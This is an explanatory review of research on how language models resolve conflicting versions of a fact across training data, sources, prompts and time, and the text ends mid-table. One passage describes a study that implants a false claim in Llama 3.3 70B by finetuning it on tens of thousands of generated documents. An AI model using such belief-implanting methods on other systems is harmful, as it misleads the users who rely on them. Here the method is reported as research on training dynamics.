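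As in mathematics, a model learning chess can apply what it learns from one example to similar ones. It has to, because most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to arbitrary facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They replaced the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones, keeping its structure, and created simulated experts who each believed a different mixture of true and false facts. They then trained GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs written from these beliefs.

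With 100 experts who were each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. Frequency matching predicts both results. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer while the errors were scattered, so greedy decoding usually picked the true answer even though the model had no rule for telling true facts from false ones.

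The number of plausible wrong answers is therefore crucial. If each source is right with probability c and otherwise picks evenly among m wrong answers, the truth is the most common answer when

c > (1 − c)/m, which is the same as c > 1/(m + 1).

If there are enough sources, they need to be right only slightly more than 2% of the time when there are 50 possible wrong cities. With four wrong options they need to be right more than 20% of the time, and for a yes-or-no question more than half the time. A model could therefore recover a person's birthplace from very unreliable sources but get a yes-or-no fact about the same person wrong.

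### When the most common answer is false

This calculation assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Real sources copy one another, rely on the same outdated reference or share a misconception. If 40% of texts give the right birthplace and 48% repeat the same wrong one, greedy decoding gives the wrong birthplace, however many texts there are.

*Odds Law* (2026) calculates how much correlated errors reduce the value of additional voters. In terms of how closely the vote settles around its expected result, n voters whose votes have correlation γ are worth only

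n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. If the shared influence only adds noise, a larger vote still approaches the truth. But if it sometimes makes most voters wrong about the same question, no number of extra voters can correct the error. By the same reasoning, a thousand web pages that all derive from one press release add little evidence to the first page, but each still counts as an exposure in training.

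A majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. Suppose three almanacs answer the same five questions and each gets two wrong. If two almanacs give the same wrong answer to each of three questions, the majority is wrong on three of the five. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as its average member.

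Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper tested finished models, not training texts, but text written by such models could carry the same errors into later training sets.

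Abreu and colleagues propose that a model can still learn the truth if people write more about subjects they know well. Suppose that 10 of 100 writers are specialists who are right about a topic 90% of the time, while the other 90 are right 5% of the time and all repeat the same misconception when they are wrong. If everyone writes equally often, 13.5% of the statements are correct. If each person instead writes about the topic in proportion to their accuracy, the specialists produce two thirds of the statements, and about 62% of all statements are correct. Greedy decoding would then give the true answer, although most of the writers believe the false one.

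In their experiment, models reached almost perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, the experts' false beliefs were still random replacements, so the experiment did not test a misconception that many of them shared. The proposed remedy also works through frequency alone. Specialists' knowledge affects how often each version of a fact appears, so the model does not need to recognise which authors are specialists.

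## Contradictory versions marked by source or style

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing outside a solution showed whether it was correct. Real text often contains a clue, such as the name of a newspaper or a careless spelling. A model can use this to fit both versions, as in the earlier example where one newspaper always gave Lyon and another always gave Turin. But the loss does not determine what the model should answer when a question names neither newspaper, so two equally common versions could get unequal probabilities.

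### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether the style of a text affects which version of a fact a model prefers. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two profiles with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Each profile appeared in only one style, such as newspaper reports for one and novels for the other. In one newspaper-style text, Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012. In a novel-style text that opens "Once upon a time", she was born in Paris in 1803.

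Each version of a person's profile appeared in five texts, so frequency alone favoured neither version. The team built these texts from templates it had produced with GPT-4, then finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on all of them for five passes.

To test the model, the team compared the probabilities of two short, plain sentences, one for each version. The preference score for style A over style B is

Pr(A, B) = (pairs in which A's version is more probable) / (all pairs).

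A score of 50% means no overall preference. The second column of results comes from a control in which the test sentences imitated a novel:

| Comparison | Plain test sentences | Novel-style test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 64.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 59.6% |
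| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | not tested |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones, but had almost no preference within either group. Like pair accuracy, the score counts how often one version is more probable than the other, not how much more probable it is. The preference varied between attributes. The newspaper version was more probable than the novel version in 80.1% of pairs about birth dates but only 55.0% of pairs about employers. Excluding birth dates lowers the score for good spelling from 59.5% to about 56%.

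On average, novel-style test sentences did not help the novel version, so the scores reflected more than how closely a test sentence resembled the training text. The wording of the test still mattered a great deal for individual attributes, but the changes largely cancelled out. The newspaper's score against the novel fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for subjects of study.

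Three other models also favoured newspapers over social media. Two were Chinese models tested on Chinese texts (57.2% and 60.1%), and the third was Pythia-6.9B (77.3%). Across the Pythia family of open models, this preference grew with model size. The preference for good spelling followed a different pattern across models, with Pythia-6.9B showing the weakest of the four (53.3%).

A simpler possible explanation for these results is that formal texts are easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting versions, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific texts and ended with higher accuracy. Formal sentences may state facts more directly, with fewer decorative words between a name and a date. That would give formal texts an advantage even if the model had learned nothing about which styles are reliable.

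### Giving an invented newspaper a track record

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. They suggest that a model learns which features of a text tend to accompany statements that agree with other texts, and that it gives more weight to statements with those features when it later trains on conflicting ones.

They tested this with invented newspaper names, which had no previous meaning. They divided the names into two groups, A and B, and began each labelled text with "According to" and one of the names. The rest of the text came from the same kind of template for both groups, so neither group was easier to learn from.

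The training data covered two sets of people. Each person in the evidence set had one text from a group A newspaper and a contradictory one from a group B newspaper, plus further texts without a source that supported one version or the other. At a ratio of 9:1, nine of these agreed with A and one with B, so A's version appeared ten times and B's twice. Each person in the test set had only two texts, one from each group. The team finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the texts together and measured its preference between the two versions for people in the test set.

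When the unlabelled texts split evenly, the preference score was close to 50%. As more of them agreed with group A, the model increasingly favoured A's version for the people in the test set. Nothing in those people's own texts favoured A, so the preference must have carried over from what the model learned about other people. At a ratio of 9:1, the preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data. The result also held when every text cited the same invented newspaper and the groups differed only in whether its volume number was below or above 1,000.

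This result is compatible with a broader form of frequency matching, in which the model matches how often each group of newspapers agrees with other texts instead of counting the statements about one person. For people in the evidence set, unlabelled texts agree with group A nine times out of ten. The test sentences are also unlabelled, so a model that extended this pattern perfectly would give A's version a probability of 0.9 for each person in the test set, and the preference score would be 100%. A newspaper that repeated a common misconception would gain the same advantage, because the advantage comes from agreement with other texts, whether or not they are true.

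The position of the newspaper's name also affected what the model learned. A language model processes text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot influence how the model processes the biography before it. The model's internal representations of texts from the same group became similar when names came first, but the two groups remained mixed when names came last. The team did not report whether moving the names also removed the preference.

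Li and colleagues applied the same method to real styles. Without supporting texts, the model strongly favoured newspaper style over novel style. This preference disappeared when equal numbers of neutral texts supported the two styles, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novel-style version. The result counts against the simpler explanation, because evidence about other people does not make a novel-style sentence any easier to learn from. However, adding neutral texts also changed the training mixture in other ways. The comparison between the balanced and 9:1 mixtures is less affected by this problem, since both contained such texts.

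### Random tags and later learning

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, examined whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model later learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote "definitions" that linked each alias to a name. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is a tag for the source and "xyz" is the alias. Each tag was a random string of six characters, so the model could learn its meaning only from the experiment.

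The first stage of finetuning contained definitions of the aliases and questions about them. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions with the other tag were always wrong, so an alias defined as Socrates might have answers that described someone from the United Kingdom.

The second stage introduced new aliases through definitions alone, with no questions. The later test treated definitions with either tag as correct. Without questions, the training loss provided no direct incentive to treat the tags differently. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted exact matches.

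Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. The first training stage lasted 20 passes over the data and the second lasted 10. Across 20 runs with different random tags, the model answered more questions correctly when an alias's definition carried the previously reliable tag. They describe the differences in learning as "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although accuracy was lower overall.

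They call this effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary next-token training produced it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as an inference about which sources are reliable, since a source's reliability would explain why some of its statements agree with other training texts.

The loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of text almost equally well, but it made more use of one kind when answering questions. In Zucchet and colleagues' terms, the tag affected how much memorised text became usable knowledge.

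The researchers also tested tags that were only sometimes right. When each tag was right half the time, it made no difference which tag a definition had. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A tag's overall reliability could therefore outweigh the answers the model had seen about a particular alias.

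When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This conflicts with the simple explanation that a good record increases learning. On this test, the first stage may have reduced learning from both the reliable and unreliable tags, with a larger reduction for the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

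The effect also depended on word order. On direct questions about names, it disappeared when the famous person's name came before the alias. This agrees with earlier evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer with A when given B. Word order may also complicate comparisons between natural styles, because a style that often places a birthplace before a person's name could be at a disadvantage regardless of its reliability.

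Each new alias in this experiment had only one definition, so the result shows that a tag can change how much a model learns from a statement even when no other version contradicts it. The newspaper test instead shows a preference between conflicting statements.

### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes which weight updates a definition produces. Learning a definition also improves the model's answer to a question about the same alias if the gradients for the two point in nearly the same direction, but if the directions are unrelated, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting better at the question.

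Before the model had trained on any second-stage definitions, these gradients were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, as this explanation predicts. The researchers suspect that training in small batches encourages this similarity. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost vanished when one batch contained nearly the whole dataset. But performance on everything else also fell, so this is not conclusive evidence about the role of batch size. It is also unclear whether the effect would be as strong in pretraining, which typically uses large batches.

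A second explanation is that the model stores the tag with each definition and retrieves it when answering. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal state during a question. It failed for definitions in the standard word order, even though those definitions produced the effect, so the model probably does not retrieve the tag when answering. A label can apparently influence learning without leaving a retrievable record of the fact's source.

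### Evidence from pretraining

Both teams ran their main experiments on models that had already finished pretraining. The original preference for newspapers existed before Li and colleagues manipulated any support ratios, so pretraining may well have produced it. However, showing that later training can create or reverse a preference does not show how the original one arose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of pretraining kept them from testing this directly.

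In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding reputable names to new texts makes their claims easier to implant, as it should if pretraining has taught models to give more weight to reputable sources in general. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting one false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For comparison, they had an AI model revise the documents to mention well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no clear difference to how strongly the finetuned model favoured the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened this preference on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

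This is evidence against a large, automatic advantage for famous names. It is weaker evidence against models learning to favor sources with a better track record, because all the documents in each run supported the same claim and nothing in them showed that one type of source was more often right. The documents also contained about 20 million tokens on a single claim. After that much repetition, a preference that matters when each version has five texts could be too small to notice.

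Source effects don't require pretraining on natural language, since they also appear in small models trained from scratch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with a transformer that had 19 million weights, excluding token embeddings. The aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight numbers. The reliable tag again led to better learning. The effect was weak but highly statistically significant across 50 runs.

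In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), a four-layer transformer was trained from scratch on equations that each began with the name of an "agent". The equations could contradict each other because every arithmetic symbol had a true and a false meaning. If a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, for example, applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20% of the time.

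The experimenters withheld one symbol from some agents, then tested how the model completed those agents' equations using it. When the other agents were consistently truthful or untruthful across all symbols, the model extended each agent's behaviour to the new symbol. When the other agents were each truthful about a different set of symbols, the model's answers showed no clear pattern, and it gave false answers even for the most truthful agent. The model therefore used an agent's truthfulness on one symbol to predict its truthfulness on another only when the training data linked the two. Every test equation named an agent, so the experiment does not show which answer the model would give if no agent were named.

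*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points to a similar limitation in real sources, whose credibility can depend on the kind of claim. If a newspaper is accurate about elections but unreliable about medicine, a single overall rating would give its medical claims too much weight and its election claims too little.

Labels can also help a model learn facts that no other text contradicts. In their capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in rarely repeated biographies caused a twentyfold loss in how much the model stored from the useful ones. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography reduced that loss to twofold after 100 exposures. After 300 exposures, the model stored as much as a model trained for 100 exposures without the extra biographies. They compare the token to a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" added to every Wikipedia paragraph. But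 the useful biographies differed from the others in how often the model saw them, not in how well they agreed with other texts.

Researchers have since added real source labels during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places the source website's domain name before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses unlabeled documents so that the finished model can work without labels.

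In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched the average score of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without them, across nine tasks. Labels for a document's educational quality, or for its topic and format, did not noticeably speed up training. Addresses may have helped more because each one identifies a specific source, whose other pages may share its subject, style and errors.

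Source labels can also have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that adding labels made models worse at inferring a document's hidden characteristics from a short stretch of text. A model that can rely on a label during training may not learn to make these inferences as well.

None of these larger pretraining experiments included controlled, conflicting versions of the same fact. Their gains could come from better predictions of each site's style and subject matter. No experiment at that scale appears to have tested whether a source label in pretraining changes the model's answer to a later question without a label.

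### When the conflict is in the prompt

Source preferences are easier to measure when both versions appear in the prompt, because the model can use the labels while it answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional subject. They measured how much adding the names of invented sources changed the probability of each answer, and presented every pair in both orders to control for position.

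Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both types of institution over both types of individual. This resembles the preference for newspapers over social media after finetuning, but only loosely, because Schuster and colleagues named the sources and kept the format the same, while the finetuning experiment varied the style and named no source.

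When the same social media user's table appeared twice against one government table, the ranking reversed and all the models favoured the social media version. The average shift was 30 points, almost as large as the 34-point shift when two different users supplied identical tables. When the prompt named both users above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The extra copy of the text therefore had much more influence than the extra source. The finetuning experiments on style used the same number of texts for each version, so their preference scores do not show how many extra copies would outweigh a preferred style.

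## Contradictions within a single document

A model can copy its answer from either of two conflicting tables in a prompt. In training, it also has two possible sources for an answer when a document repeats a fact. For example, an article may give a person's birthplace in its first sentence and again further down. At the second mention, the model can predict the city from its weights or copy it from the first mention. If the two mentions disagree, copying gives the wrong city, so training penalises it. The document also adds another version of the fact to the training data.

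Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested how documents that contradict themselves affect whether a model relies on facts from its training or from its prompt. The paper revises their *Training Dynamics of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge Utilization in Language Models* (2025). They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on synthetic biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. Training lasted 16,000 steps of 128 sequences each. When all people appeared equally often, each appeared in about 41 documents, assuming one document per sequence.

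The model took three tests. In the recall test, it completed a probe about a person from the training data, with no other information in the prompt. In the reading test, the prompt first described a person who never appeared in training, so the answer could come only from the prompt. In the conflict test, the prompt gave false attributes for a person from the training data, to see whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt.

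### From one mention to several

When each document stated an attribute only once, the model learned to recall facts from its weights but not to copy them from the context. Copying could not lower the training loss because the answer never appeared earlier in the document.

When documents repeated the attributes, the model learned both to read them from the prompt and to recall them from memory. It learned reading first, probably because one copying mechanism works for everyone, while recall requires storing each person's attributes separately. However, it then relied too much on the prompt, mostly following it in the conflict test even for people whose attributes it could recall almost perfectly. Copying had always given the right answer in training, so the loss had never penalised it.

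Transformers copy largely through induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that these heads form only if repetitions are frequent and reliable enough, and that reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. When a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier one, the heads formed if the same token came next at least 30% of the time, but not at 20%. A first mention that is right 99% of the time is far more reliable than that, so rare errors should not stop a model from learning to copy.

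Repetition within documents may also weaken recall. With 100,000 or 200,000 people, the model learned to read facts from the context but not to recall them from its weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that these populations exceeded the model's capacity, but a more likely cause is that each person now appeared in only 10 to 20 documents, and that the model could predict the repeated mentions without having memorized that person's attributes. A capacity limit seems unlikely because the four attributes amount to about 38 bits per person, so 200,000 people require 7.6 million bits, or 0.3 bits for each of the model's 25 million weights outside its token tables. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored several times as much per weight.

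Experiments with larger models support the second part of this explanation. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) finetuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by eight documents. Models finetuned with a larger share of documents from the question's field did better when the prompt included supporting documents, but worse when it included misleading documents or none.

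### One wrong first mention in a hundred

In the third manipulation, Kim and colleagues corrupted a small share of the first mentions and left the later ones correct. An error rate of 1% was enough to change the outcome of the conflict test. The model still mostly answered from the prompt early in training, but switched to memory once its recall was good. Higher error rates made the switch happen earlier.

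Copying from an earlier mention can be no more reliable than that mention. Suppose the first mention of a birth city is wrong 1% of the time, and any of the 199 other cities is equally likely to replace the right one. Copying then gives the right city 99% of the time. Even a model that copies and allows for these errors has an average loss of about 0.11 nats on the later mention. Without errors, its loss would be zero, so memorizing the city could not lower it.

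Now suppose that the model's memory gives the true city a probability m and spreads the rest evenly over the others. If memory favours Turin and the first mention says Lyon, the odds that memory is right are

m × e : (1 − m) × (1 − e).

The number of cities cancels out, so memory is the better choice whenever its accuracy, m, is greater than 1 − e, where e is the prompt's error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold is 99%. Kim and colleagues' model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.997 without help from the prompt, which makes the odds 0.00997 to 0.00297, or about 3.4 to 1, in favour of memory. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold falls to 95%, which memory reaches earlier in training. If the prompt has no errors, it is the better choice however good the memory is.

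Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, derive a similar rule for a simplified learner that combines a memory with a copier and relies on whichever has the lower error for each input. Misleading examples in the context keep the copier's error above a minimum, while the memory's error keeps falling as the same input recurs. They also finetuned Gemini Nano 1 (1.8 billion weights) on where eight people live. When a prompt placed one of these people in an invented city, the original model always gave that city, but the finetuned model sometimes gave the memorised one.

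### The cost for unfamiliar people

By the same arithmetic, an ideal learner would keep relying on the prompt for people it had learned nothing about, because the prompt is right 99 times in 100 and a guess at the birth city is right once in 200. Kim and colleagues' model largely stopped doing so. After training with equal frequencies and 1% errors, it scored only 31.5% on the reading test, although the prompt contained every answer. With 5% errors, it scored 16.8%.

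The model's attention changed in a way that fits this decline. Early in training, the last token of a probe attended mainly to the attribute in the prompt. Later, it attended to the person's name in the probe, as it would for recall, even when the name was new to the model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model rarely needed to copy once it had memorized the facts about everyone in its training data. Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, could then have weakened the little-used copying mechanism.

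Making some people appear more often than others prevented most of this damage, and it also shortens the learning plateau. With these skewed frequencies, reading accuracy was 84.0% at an error rate of 1% and 63.9% at 5%. If a person's frequency is inversely proportional to their rank (α = 1), the most common person appears in about 180,000 documents and the rarest in about four. The model therefore keeps training on people it cannot recall, and copying keeps lowering its loss.

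Whether skew helps depends on its amount and on the task. With α at 0.5, reading still deteriorated. With α at 2, recall did not develop, and only about the 1,100 most common people would be expected to appear even once. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports a less favourable effect in a different task. With α at 1.2 or 1.5, its model memorised the common tokens and failed completely on rare ones, and it kept more of its use of context when tokens were equally frequent than under any skewed distribution.

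### The same memory, different answers

When the prompt contradicted its memory, the model trained with skewed frequencies and 1% errors followed memory for common people and the prompt for rare people. With skewed frequencies but no errors, it mostly followed the prompt, even for the most common people.

The errors barely changed what the model remembered. When Kim and colleagues tested recall in models trained on repeated mentions, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.998 without errors and 0.997 with 1% errors. They also identified the attention heads that contribute most to reading and changed the strength of their output. The table shows how the models trained with skewed frequencies then answered conflicts about common people:

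| Strength of the reading heads | No errors in training: memory / prompt | 1% errors in training: memory / prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 88.0% / 7.0% | 100% / 0% |
| Halved | 42.8% / 40.0% | 98.3% / 0.5% |
| Normal | 19.5% / 69.5% | 97.0% / 1.8% |
| Doubled | 9.3% / 81.8% | 74.8% / 17.5% |

With the reading heads switched off, the model trained without errors gave the remembered answer in 88% of conflicts. It had stored the facts, but it normally answered from the prompt instead. The model trained with errors had learned from them when to answer from memory.

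This result differs from storing one version of a fact over another. When separate documents disagree about whether someone was born in Lyon or Turin, training determines how much probability the model assigns to each city from memory. In this experiment, the errors were scattered and rare, so no false version appeared often enough to compete with the true one. The outcome could differ if the same wrong city kept appearing in a person's first mentions.

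### Signs of the same shift in real pretraining

Kim and colleagues looked for this pattern in checkpoints of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and of OLMo 7B. The recall test asked for the capitals of real countries, the reading test used 100 invented countries, and the conflict test put false capitals in the prompt. In both model families, reading developed before recall, and the models followed the prompt at first but later shifted towards memory. At the end of pretraining, the largest Pythia model answered 86.8% of conflicts from memory and 5.3% from the prompt. The figures for OLMo were 55.1% and 38.9%. Pythia kept its ability to read about invented countries, as expected from the experiments with skewed frequencies.

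The match is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, because nobody varied the number of contradictions in these models' training text. Copying from web text can also fail for reasons other than contradiction. On a page about several countries, for example, the next capital mentioned often belongs to a different country from the last one.

Capitals are also an unusually easy test of memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted six kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the memorised answer for 30% of capitals but only 7% of company headquarters, partly because smaller models had never learned many of the headquarters. Larger models relied more on memory, and 17 models gave the memorised answer clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no effect of frequency.

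How often a model follows the prompt rather than its memory is hard to summarise in one number, because the exact prompt can matter more than any of the factors above. Rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of cases in which Pythia 2.8B followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. Many other models followed the prompt less often after the same change.

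The shift during pretraining may also be less smooth than it looks. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo 3 checkpoints examples with reversed labels, such as praise for a film marked "negative". Across checkpoints, the models repeatedly switched between following these examples and using the labels' usual meaning. In another test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within 40 billion tokens. A study that tests only a few widely spaced checkpoints could miss such jumps.

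### What instruction tuning changes

Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. Before this tuning, the models in Kim and colleagues' tests answered more often from memory than from the prompt when the two conflicted. Tuning on a dataset called Tulu reversed this. Answers based on the prompt rose from 5.3% to 77.7% of conflicts for Pythia 6.9B, and from 38.9% to 71.6% for OLMo 7B.

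The timing of the test affects this result. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia 6.9B and two other models throughout tuning on the same dataset. Reliance on the prompt rose, then fell. For Llama 2 7B, it climbed from 30% to 60% before dropping to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve. They attribute the fall to examples in which the prompt only repeats what the model already knows. Once the model has learned to use the prompt where it must, these examples dominate the updates, and the model can predict their answers from memory. Use of context seems to have declined for a similar reason in the experiment on biographies with equal frequencies.

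The tuning data also affects how often a model follows the passage it is given. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained versions of the same models on instructions with and without supporting documents. On questions whose passages contradict well-known facts, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 75.1% of the time after training with documents and 54.1% after training without them.

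Other finished models show the opposite of the reversal Kim and colleagues found. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with their pretrained versions. When the prompt stated a false claim in one short sentence, the pretrained models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in 22% to 37%. When a longer, coherent passage supported the claim, all the models followed it at least 88% of the time.

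The tuning data in these comparisons differs in many ways at once. Kim and colleagues isolated one difference, whether the documents contain errors, by training their own small models further on biographies of 1,000 people for 500 steps. A model pretrained with 1% errors relied less on memory after training on error-free documents. A model pretrained without errors relied more on memory after training on documents with errors, especially for facts it recalled confidently. Higher error rates strengthened this link between confidence and reliance on memory.

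## Presenting one version of a fact after another

Conflicting versions of a fact often come from different times. When a person changes jobs, for example, older texts name one employer and newer texts another. If a model trains on the older texts first, it usually gives the later version, sometimes even when the earlier one appeared more often. It can still give the earlier version if that version keeps reappearing, or if the learning rate has fallen so low that the model barely learns from new text.

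### The same careers in two orders

*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested the effect of order with synthetic biographies that change over time. The data for the smallest model consisted of 1,000 records about each of 25,000 invented people, dated between 2000 and 2024. In one record for 2010, John Ivy Bi studied photography at Bowdoin College and worked at Under Armour in San Jose. Birth dates and birthplaces never change, but a typical person changes university and subject three times, and employer and employer's city ten times.

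Zhao and Zhu trained GPT-2-style models with 110, 350 and 682 million weights from scratch on these records alone, passing over them five times. One version of the training text listed each person's records in order from 2000 to 2024, and the other put the same records in random order. Each version came in three forms, with the year stated in every record, in half of them or in none.

The tests used two kinds of question. A dated question names a year, and any value the person held that year counts as correct. For an undated question, only the latest value is correct.

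When every record included its year, the 110M model trained in chronological order answered dated questions well only for the period it had just trained on. In each of the five passes, its accuracy for 2005 rose when training reached that year and fell soon afterwards. The model's answers therefore depended on how recently it had trained on a record, not on how late the record's date was. The model trained on shuffled records answered well for all the years tested, even during the first pass.

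### Questions without a year

A model may get a question about 2005 wrong because it ignores the year, so undated questions show more directly which version it tends to give. In the clearest comparison, Zhao and Zhu took a 110M model trained on shuffled records, half of them dated, and trained it further on records it had already seen. For each person, 100 dated records covered every value the person had held, and 200 undated records included every change. One run presented the undated records in date order, while the other shuffled all the records.

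| Training | Undated questions answered with the latest value |
|---|---|
| Before the extra stage | 25% |
| After the extra stage, all records shuffled | 22% |
| After the extra stage, undated records in date order | 93% |

Both runs used the same records, so frequency cannot explain the gap. The two low scores are close to what a model would get by always giving the most frequent value. If changes fall at random, one person in four will have spent the longest time at the latest of their four universities, and one in eleven at the latest of their eleven employers. The average across the four attributes that change is about 17%.

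The model trained in date order usually gave a person's last employer, although the same arithmetic implies that an earlier one typically had about three times as many exposures. With eleven employers, the one held longest takes up about 27% of a person's records on average, and the last one only 9%.

The model also kept the earlier values, and answered 98% of questions correctly when they named a year. The extra stage had included dated records in shuffled order, so the model could use a stated year to recall an old value, while it gave the latest value if the question had no year. The year acted as a marker, much like the newspaper names in Li and colleagues' experiments.

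Zhao and Zhu found a similar pattern with 25,000 invented software tools, each with 25 versions. They shuffled the records of the older versions and presented the last four versions in order. When asked about a tool without a specified version, the model gave the latest value 98% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained on the same records fully shuffled.

They also continued training Gemma-2-9B-it, a released model, on 5,324 real facts that change over time, such as who coaches Tottenham Hotspur. After training in date order, its accuracy on undated questions rose from 42% to 98%. This is weaker evidence about order, because the training records were questions and answers about these facts, and training on them in any order could have produced much of the rise.

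### Why date order makes the year redundant

Over the whole training text, the loss of any given set of weights is the same in either order. But gradient descent works through the text in short stretches, so Zhao and Zhu calculated how much a model could gain from using the year within one stretch. Let V be the value, Y the year and F the fact in question, such as John Ivy Bi's employer. Then

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | F).

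The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the average number of bits that the year provides about the value once the fact in question is known.

Suppose a person leaves Google for PepsiCo at the end of 2010. A stretch of ordered text might contain ten of this person's records from 2005 to 2008, all naming Google. A model can predict the employer perfectly without the year, so using the year doesn't lower its loss. A shuffled stretch might contain five records from before the move and five from after. A model that ignores the year does best by giving each employer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit per record. A model that uses the year can predict every employer with certainty, so using the year lowers the loss by 1 bit per record.

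In the ordered text, a person's value stayed the same from one record to the next about 99% of the time, compared with about 20% after shuffling. Zhao and Zhu estimate that the year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in an ordered stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. The model trained on ordered text could therefore keep its loss low without learning a separate answer for each year, by replacing Google with PepsiCo when the records changed.

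Training on a contradictory version directly lowers the old answer's score. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If each employer is a single token and the correct one is PepsiCo, the slope of the loss with respect to Google's score equals the probability that the model gives Google. If that probability is 0.9, the update lowers Google's score sharply. Text about other subjects doesn't directly lower Google's score on this question, so a contradictory version should erase an old answer faster than unrelated text does.

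### How quickly the next version takes over

Zhao and Zhu then taught the finished models one further change at a time. They trained a small set of added weights on a sentence stating a new value, and stopped when that value became more probable than the strongest of the old ones. The table gives the median number of steps:

| Model and training text | Ordered | Shuffled | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
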